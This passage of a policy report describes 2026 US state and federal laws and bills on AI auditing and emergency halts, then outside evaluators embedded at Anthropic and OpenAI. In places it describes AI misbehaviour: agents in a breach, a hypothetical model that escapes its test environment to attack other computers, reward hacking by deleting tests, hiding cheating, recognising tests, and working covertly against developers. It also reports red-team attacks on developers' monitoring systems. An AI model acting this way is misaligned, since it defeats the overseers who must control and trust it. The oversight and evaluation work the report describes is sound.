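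The Assembly committee added the current clause in July. Under it, an audit of an AI system against a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm from that system. The developer can tell the jury about the audit, and the jury can decide how much weight to give it. A court might well have admitted such evidence without the clause. SB 813 also provides that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

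This outcome largely meets Weil's objection to legal shields, but it removes most of what Ball wanted to offer developers in exchange for joining. A cautious developer might see a voluntary audit as a legal risk, because a report listing unrepaired faults could help its opponents in court. The remaining incentives are the commercial ones Fathom has described, which depend on insurers and customers caring about the designation.

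### A register of auditors

On the day Newsom signed SB 813, he also signed AB 1405, which regulates auditors whether or not they seek a designation. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may offer, sell or perform a covered AI audit. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

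The independence rules bar auditors from reviewing systems that they designed or ran for the client. A firm may not assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the client in the previous twelve months, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft would have made auditors wait twelve months after an audit before working for the client. The final law lets them start talks as soon as the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes for a job still has a reason to please the client.

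The audit report must describe the results, possible remedies and any material gaps in the evidence or access available to the auditor, such as logs the developer withheld. The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The agency may investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Members of the public can complain, but they will rarely have seen the report, and a client is unlikely to complain about a lenient one. The auditor's own employees are therefore the most likely to complain, and the law protects them from retaliation.

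Registration is also not accreditation, because the agency does not test applicants' competence. The auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and an operating procedure from which it may remove trade secrets. The register must carry a prominent notice that listing is not an endorsement. Licensed accountants can meet most of the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

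As of July 2026, California had thus set rules for AI auditors but had not enacted any requirement for an independent audit of AI. The Assembly committee reviewed two years of bills on automated decisions, health care and companion chatbots, several of which had lost their audit requirements as they moved through the legislature. It found a likely explanation for the lack of a requirement in a letter from business groups opposing AB 1405, who called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and complained that auditors lacked common standards and professional accountability. The committee thought legislators first needed a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

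That is the best argument for SB 813 and AB 1405, and it would justify a voluntary start if a requirement followed. It is less clear that the business groups would then accept a requirement. TechNet, a technology trade association that signed the letter, also opposed SB 813, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. A voluntary start is also difficult for auditing firms, which have to hire expensive specialists before they can show that they are competent and will hesitate to do so without clients. Illinois chose to begin with a mandate, which would bring clients.

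### One Illinois audit, from hiring to publication

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The law, officially the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds as SB 53. A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that first passes that mark in 2028 would become a large developer on 1 January 2029, and its audit duty would begin 90 days later.

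A developer that is already large when the main duties start on 1 January 2028 must have a published framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds for its models, protects unreleased models from theft and manages risks from models that it uses only internally. Its framework might promise, for example, that staff will finish testing every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before releasing it.

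The developer then chooses an auditor, and no agency approves the choice. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer can pay for the work if the fee does not depend on the findings. The Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a firm that also sells safety advice to the developer would be eligible.

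The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer published in redacted form. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of papers. These restrictions make sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, but they also make it harder for the auditor to recheck a claim later, or to prove what a document contained if the developer disputes it.

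Suppose the auditor compares the test records with the release dates and finds that one model went on sale two weeks before the weapons tests ended. The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements. It must describe the early release as a material deviation, explain it and add any recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest.

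The auditor's role ends with the report. If the developer receives the report on 1 October, it has until 31 October to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General can then sue over the early release, because a developer violates the law by breaking its own framework.

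The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. It requires the developer to hire an auditor each year, but the 30-day period begins only when the report arrives, so the public may see nothing until late 2028 or later.

### What the Illinois audit would miss

The developer in this example got into trouble because its promise was precise. If its framework had promised only to test new models "in a timely manner", the same early release might not have counted as a deviation. The Act requires developers to describe their approach to each of the ten topics but sets no minimum standard for that approach. A developer can also loosen an inconvenient promise. It then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so the public could learn of the change after the model is already on sale. This kind of audit gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because a demanding framework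 carries a greater risk of a bad report than a weak one.

Singer and colleagues' defence of SB 53 also applies here. Developers know more than legislators about testing frontier models, and a test written into a statute could soon be out of date. The Illinois Act partly remedies evasive frameworks by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The audit covers this ban because it is in the same section as the framework rules. An auditor who found internal test results that contradicted the developer's public assurances would have to report the contradiction, even if the developer had fully followed its framework.

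The audit does not cover incident reporting. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the auditor has to check compliance only with the section on frameworks, and the reporting duty is in a different section. The definition of an incident is also narrow. A breach like the one at Hugging Face would qualify only if it injured someone, if it caused harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or if the agents had deceived their developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The Act covers internal models better. Developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and the auditor can check whether they did.

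The Illinois General Assembly requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a settled meaning for company accounts, where an auditor can look up how to verify a bank balance, but no comparable rulebook yet explains how to verify that a developer's tests for dangerous capabilities were good enough. Two competent firms could therefore examine the same developer and disagree about whether it had substantially complied, and the developer may choose between them.

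Officials would have trouble spotting a lenient audit, because they too receive the report "with redactions", even if they ask for access. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation. But the Act creates no routine way to get them. If the developer redacted the passage about the early release, citing security, the Attorney General might not know there was anything to investigate.

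The audit schedule leaves another gap. A developer that completes its audit in March and releases a much more capable model in April may not need another audit until the following year. The new model requires a new transparency report, but the developer writes that report itself.

The Act caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer at the $500 million threshold, that is 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, it is 0.01% and 0.03%. A developer that refused to hire an auditor would risk no more than $1 million for the first violation. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, which gives injured people no new right to do so.

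A published audit can still hurt a developer more than the fine does. Customers, investors and journalists can read it, and the Act preserves existing legal remedies, so someone with an ordinary negligence claim could cite the audit in court. Pritzker argued that the law would benefit industry and the public while Congress failed to act, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, which suggests that they consider the audits workable and may also mean that they don't expect them to cost much.

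Even with these gaps, the Illinois audit improves on SB 53. Outsiders have difficulty detecting when a developer breaks its published framework, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation expected California to act only in egregious cases. In Illinois, an auditor with access to the developer's records must check compliance every year and sign a conclusion. The state could strengthen the audit considerably, without writing a technical standard, by sending officials the unredacted report and extending the audit to incident reporting.

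The Act also has some means of adapting. Developers must review their frameworks every year, and from January 2029 the emergency agency must report annually to the legislature and recommend any changes to the law. But officials cannot adjust the 10²⁶ threshold themselves, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, the Act will not cover those models until legislators amend it.

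### Other states, and the risk of conflicting rules

Several other states have taken up verification. Ohio has an IVO bill, HB 628, and Connecticut's SB 5 includes a pilot programme. Virginia chose to study the issue, with a report due on 1 November 2026, and New York legislators have introduced verification bills. In its letter against SB 813, TechNet cited Ohio and Connecticut as evidence of a growing patchwork, in which developers would face several sets of "best practices" that might be technically incompatible.

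California's law, SB 813, requires the state agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept audits that a company commissioned under substantially similar requirements. An Illinois audit could therefore count towards an assessment in California. Illinois will let developers comply through a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent. Illinois does not allow this for other states' laws, and a California designation has no official status in Illinois. A developer could still choose a California IVO for its Illinois audit, which would give the designation a practical use that California's law does not guarantee.

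## Bills that would license or assign the evaluators and let the state intervene

An Illinois auditor who discovers a danger can only describe it in a report. Four proposals published between June and December 2026, none of which is law, would give outside evaluators more official standing. Three of them would also let a public authority halt a model, but they differ on who must first be convinced of the danger.

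- The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* is a discussion draft that two members of the US House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released on 4 June. Nobody had formally introduced it by December, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).
- The *FRONTIER Act*, H.R. 9925, is a narrower bill that the same two members and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, lists no action after the House sent it to two committees that day. It will lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.
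- Anthropic's draft is a confidential text that the company circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported.
- AB 1 is a California bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December. Her office describes it in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

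| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AB 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves evaluators | A federal centre licenses them | A Commerce Department official licenses them | They register with the Commerce Department | The state assigns them |
| Who chooses one for a developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The state |
| How often they check | Twice a year | At least every six months | Periodically | Continuously, from inside the company |
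| What can follow a bad finding | A lawsuit over a breach of the Act | An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | A court order | An emergency order from a state office |
| State laws displaced | Laws on model development, for three years | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Some, including laws on disclosure and incident reports | None |

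### Licensed evaluators and the test they would apply

Both House texts adopt Fathom's independent verification organisations (IVOs), and Fathom welcomed the FRONTIER Act. Under the June draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs. The center is part of the Commerce Department and already tests models that developers volunteer. The FRONTIER Act would give the licensing role to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Both texts would require applicants to submit their methods and a plan for keeping them up to date, and to show that they are independent of the AI industry.

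The developer would then hire an IVO itself and could still look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act would also leave each IVO with very few possible clients. Only "very large" developers would need one, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Hadfield and Clark had warned that competition is hard to sustain with so few clients. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly compliance audit, on terms close to those in Illinois.

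Under both texts, a careless IVO can lose its licence. The June draft requires the federal centre to revoke a licence if models that the IVO verified turn out not to have been safe enough. The FRONTIER Act adds an exception for an IVO that reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the developer then failed to carry out. This comes close to the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues modelled, since an IVO would lose income for missing a fault but not for reporting one. It shares the weakness that somebody in government has to discover the missed fault.

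People harmed by a missed fault could seldom sue the IVO. Both texts make a licensed IVO immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. The injured person would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. A company that lost only data would have no claim against the IVO. Few assessors could pay a billion-dollar claim, so some protection may be necessary to attract any. But a careless IVO would then risk little beyond its licence, whereas the insurers in Weil's proposal would pay for their own misjudgements.

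An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer kept its promises. An IVO would also judge whether the promises were good enough, so a developer couldn't pass just by keeping vague ones. A model's anticipated benefits would have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. For example, a model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass if the chance of catastrophe were 1% (an expected loss of $10 billion) but fail if it were 3% ($30 billion). Evaluators have no reliable way to tell those two probabilities apart. A team that can test a model's knowledge of pathogens also has no special skill in forecasting its economic benefits, so a developer with an optimistic forecast would have an advantage.

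Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They argued that the summer's incidents had shown the limits of voluntary transparency. The letter does not propose a procedure for halting a model.

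Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that would meet the first two requests. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes how the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, would write standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. Government and private testers would examine the models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested dividing the work by expertise, with national security specialists testing for weapons risks and private testers covering risks such as agents that deceive their operators. This division is sensible because much of the knowledge needed to test for weapons risks is secret. But the framework contains no bill text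 and leaves enforcement to later negotiation.

The FRONTIER Act would take a middle course by having the under secretary set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year, while IVOs devised the tests. The under secretary would also review the size thresholds every two years, but could only raise them. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). As in Illinois, dangerous models trained with less computing would not be covered until legislators changed the law. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in June. That threshold would cover some of those models from the start.

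### A flaw found a week before release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 8 June. On 1 June, an evaluator finds that when the model gets stuck on a hard task, it breaks out of its test environment and attacks outside computers. The developer's safeguards do not stop it. The evaluator concludes that a general release could soon lead to a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion.

Under the Great American AI Act, the government might hear nothing until the day a model is released. An IVO has seven days to tell the federal centre that an earlier favourable assessment no longer holds. It also has seven days to alert the US Attorney General, and any state attorneys general who have asked for such referrals, but only if the developer's failure to comply with the audit rules creates the danger. This second duty would not cover a dangerous model built by a developer that had cooperated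 fully.

The centre could not delay the release. The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, but would have to prove that the developer had breached the Act, for example by breaking a promise in its own framework. Each violation could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's column for a privacy professionals' association, notes that the draft gives no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

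The process would be faster under the FRONTIER Act. The IVO would have to refer the danger to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, by 4 June. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An imminent catastrophic risk is a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Secretary would normally first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip that step if the danger were too close.

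An order served on 5 June would take effect at once and prevent the release. It could also stop training or internal use, and unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would cover later models trained largely on the halted model's outputs. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request and show that adequate evidence supported the order. The provisional order would lapse by 20 July. To block the release for longer, the Secretary would need to make a full written finding and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

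Anthropic's draft has a similar deadline but a different decision-maker. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that finished on 1 June would have to report by 4 June. If it found the flaw on 1 June but needed two more weeks to finish the assessment, the deadline would be 18 June, after the release.

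The Commerce Department could not halt the model on its own. Stanciuc reported that the government would have to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, and meet almost the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act. Federal judges can act within hours in an emergency, but if the evaluator used the full 72 hours, government lawyers would have only four days to turn a technical finding into evidence that would persuade a judge.

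Under AB 1, an evaluator would work inside the company on the state's behalf, much as outside evaluators now work at Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements. The bill's strongest requirements, including the embedded evaluators, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. The bill would also widen California's definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control cases like those of summer 2026, so an attack on outside computers during testing would probably qualify. The developer would have to report it within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

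The California Office of Emergency Services could then order the developer to suspend the model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. Such orders could be used to contain an incident or obtain information about one, according to the summary from Bauer-Kahan's office. The summary gives no standard of proof, time limit or route of appeal for the orders, and it does not specify who would pay the evaluators.

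If the evaluator instead thinks the flaw would cause serious but smaller harm, such as a series of break-ins costing $200 million, none of the three federal texts would allow an emergency halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO might still have to send a supplemental report. The developer would then have a week to reply, and the IVO another week to assess the reply. The developer would have three weeks in all to send the result to the under secretary. If the report arrived on 1 June, that deadline would be 22 June, two weeks after the release. California could act sooner if the flaw had already caused an incident that met AB 1's definition.

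### How much proof a halt should require

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft set almost the same threshold of danger for halting a model. The FRONTIER Act lets officials halt a model and defend the decision afterwards, while Anthropic's draft requires them to convince a judge first.

Lawmakers have good reasons to make a halt difficult. Tests for dangerous capabilities are still unreliable, so an evaluator may be wrong, and a false alarm would keep a useful product from customers. Even a brief delay can be expensive in a competitive market. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office presented the FRONTIER Act as a way to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive."

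The Secretary of Commerce, a presidential appointee, could also use a halt for political ends, such as punishing one company or helping its rival. To guard against this, Obernolte and Trahan's bill would require the Secretary to notify Congress of every order within three days and forbid repeating a provisional order on the same facts. It would also bar other federal officials, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the bill's procedure. But courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds, so a Secretary acting in bad faith could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days.

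Anthropic's draft would prevent that by giving the decision to a judge. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised by Newsquawk, a financial news service. Anthropic had also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek or impose injunctions, and pressed for public disclosure of risks. In September, Semafor described the senators' bill as the only one with a chance before 2027. Cruz has separately called for a role for "independent judges" in AI safety, Roll Call reported.

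Critics of a demanding legal test for intervention fear that officials would act too late. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Before a release, there may be no victims or attack to show a judge, only test results that the developer's experts can dispute. If the developer publishes a model's weights, no later order can recall the copies.

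Supporters of AB 1 also expect little time to react. Thomas Woodside co-founded the Secure AI Project, which sponsors the bill. He told followers that AI systems might begin fully improving themselves in 2027, but stressed that this was uncertain. Bauer-Kahan wants the state to be able to shut models down "if the risks are too high", which is a much looser condition than imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic's June policy framework asked for more than the October draft. Quartz reported that the framework would let the government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks, and that it named AI-accelerated AI development as one of four such risks. Bot Mutiny lists three dangers that would justify a halt under the October draft, and AI-accelerated AI development is not among them. An Anthropic spokesperson nevertheless told Politico that the bill represented the June proposals and called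 them "sensible policies".

How much evidence officials should need to halt a release depends partly on how long the halt lasts. Suppose keeping the model off the market costs $10 million a day and would prevent a cyberattack costing $10 billion. A four-day pause costs $40 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is above 0.4%. A 45-day halt costs $450 million, so the chance must be above 4.5%. The figures are invented, but they support letting officials impose a short pause on modest evidence and requiring much stronger evidence for a longer one. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this logic, although 45 days is a long time to wait for a judge. A provisional order that lapsed after a week unless a court extended it would address much of the worry about political misuse and still stop the release in the example.

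A second California bill would let the state intervene without proving that a particular model is dangerous. SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day as AB 1, would let the Office of Emergency Services limit how much computing developers use for frontier research. The office could also delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing to reducing risk. Developers would publish monthly figures on their computing use, subject to independent verification. Such a limit could take effect before anyone found a flaw, but it would also slow developers whose models were safe.

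### What would happen to state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state law. Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of many state ones, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office advertised the FRONTIER Act as a way to give developers a single standard. Earlier attempts at preemption went much further. One would have banned state AI regulation for ten years, but senators voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop it from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

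The Great American AI Act would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their deployment or use. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the block to have the greatest effect on California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's similar RAISE Act. It also expects disputes over where development ends. A state could probably regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a rule that forced the company to retrain the chatbot before release might count as regulating development. Both the block and the federal audits would expire after three years. Since developers would have a year to hire their first IVO, the audit system might run for only two years before Congress had to renew it.

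The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower but permanent. States could not impose new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and apply general laws to developers. Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets.

That preemption would take effect on enactment, but the federal duties would start later. Developers would not need to publish their federal frameworks until a year after enactment. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once the first suitable IVO was licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. If that licence came six months after the rules, the first assessment might not begin until two years after enactment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic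 Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that displacing state laws before evaluation methods and certified assessors exist could leave neither level of government in effective control. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement was working.

Anthropic took a position close to that in its June framework, which said that states should keep their full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from state lawsuits (Anthropic, 2026). The October draft would nevertheless override some state laws, and after the criticism Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough", according to Stanciuc. The September coalition opposed exchanging strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

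The FRONTIER Act would probably prevent California from placing AB 1's evaluators inside developers, because it bars states from requiring outside assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not clearly bar states from ordering a developer to stop a model, since that is not among the three subjects it reserves for federal law. California might therefore still be able to stop a model, but without those evaluators to advise it on when to do so.

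## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Under AB 1, California would assign evaluators to work inside AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to host outside evaluators, but each company picked its own and had a large say in the terms. The idea became prominent on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging developers to improve their models more slowly. Krywko explains in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei wanted evaluators inside each company so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access".

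In October, Anthropic gave that kind of access to six staff members of METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. In November, OpenAI announced narrower agreements with METR and three other organisations.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. METR complained that it had little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR thought it could have drawn higher scores from the models with more effort, so a rushed test can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

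*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons why more time would not solve the whole problem. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alarm. And a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Apollo argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face breach.

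Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. Suppose a model in training earns a reward whenever its code fails no tests, and halfway through it learns to delete the tests. Engineers notice and penalise this, and the deletions stop. Anyone who tests the finished model will see no cheating. An evaluator with saved copies from the middle of training, a log of the rewards and the engineers' notes can investigate whether the penalty removed the cheating or taught the model to hide it. Apollo Research wants third parties to perform such "training-run assessments" routinely. It has an interest in the idea because it plans to perform them itself, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who does the work.

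Safeguards are also hard to judge from outside. METR lists two exercises from 2026 in which visitors attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. A METR employee spent three weeks doing this at Anthropic, and a two-person team from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's system. Both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities. This is probably the best evidence so far for close access, because so few people found weaknesses so quickly in systems that a tester of the finished model would never have seen.

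Documents alone may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Auditors mainly need access to people who can explain which documents matter.

Developers had been widening access before the autumn. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers also gave it access to their most capable internal models and to the raw "chains of thought" in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR assessed each company as a whole and intended to repeat the assessments periodically, whether or not anyone had released a new model. But METR could include a company's non-public information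 in the report only with that company's approval.

### METR's access at Anthropic, and its first findings

The six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access to internal tools is similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR may publish its findings and that Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of those categories.

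Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company doesn't simply publish the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators are supposed to study the material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

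METR published its first results from this closer access on 5 November. The work had started on 12 August, two months before the announcement, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

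METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If that feedback became strong enough, models might improve faster than anyone could make them safe. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of model capabilities, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, but including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

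Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is believable, since a description of how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to its rivals. But it also means that Anthropic has a strong commercial reason to withhold evidence on the subject where the public needs it most.

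The terms for that report were also looser than the October announcement suggests. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whether or not it fell into a predefined category. METR could share its main conclusions freely. It could also disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used that right to publish a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The report is therefore more informative to readers who trust METR than to sceptics, who learn mainly how much is missing.

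METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low, but that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

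The public statement may have been true, but it sounded more certain than the private one, and outsiders could only have known that by reading both. Despite the missing evidence, METR's conclusions prompted calls for new regulation of AI systems that build better AI.

### Four narrower agreements at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's seven principles included time to fix a problem before anyone published it. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

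| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions of the model, its recorded behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
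| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks on site, with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own software |

OpenAI and METR agreed that METR would assess one training run. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organizations have also agreed in principle to a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

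Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and a workspace, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

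Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. The restriction is serious because the model that led the Hugging Face breach was an internal research prototype. If Transluce found that a similar prototype attacked outside computers, the board committee would learn of it from the complete report, but the public would not. The committee will still get more than Illinois officials, who are due to receive only redacted audit reports.

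Apollo Research faces a different restriction, on what it can use from conversations with OpenAI employees. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the rule in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. For example, if an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only once OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it gives the company the most control over facts that only its employees know.

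The engineer may never mention the monitoring system. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to complain about management would have good reason not to approach Apollo.

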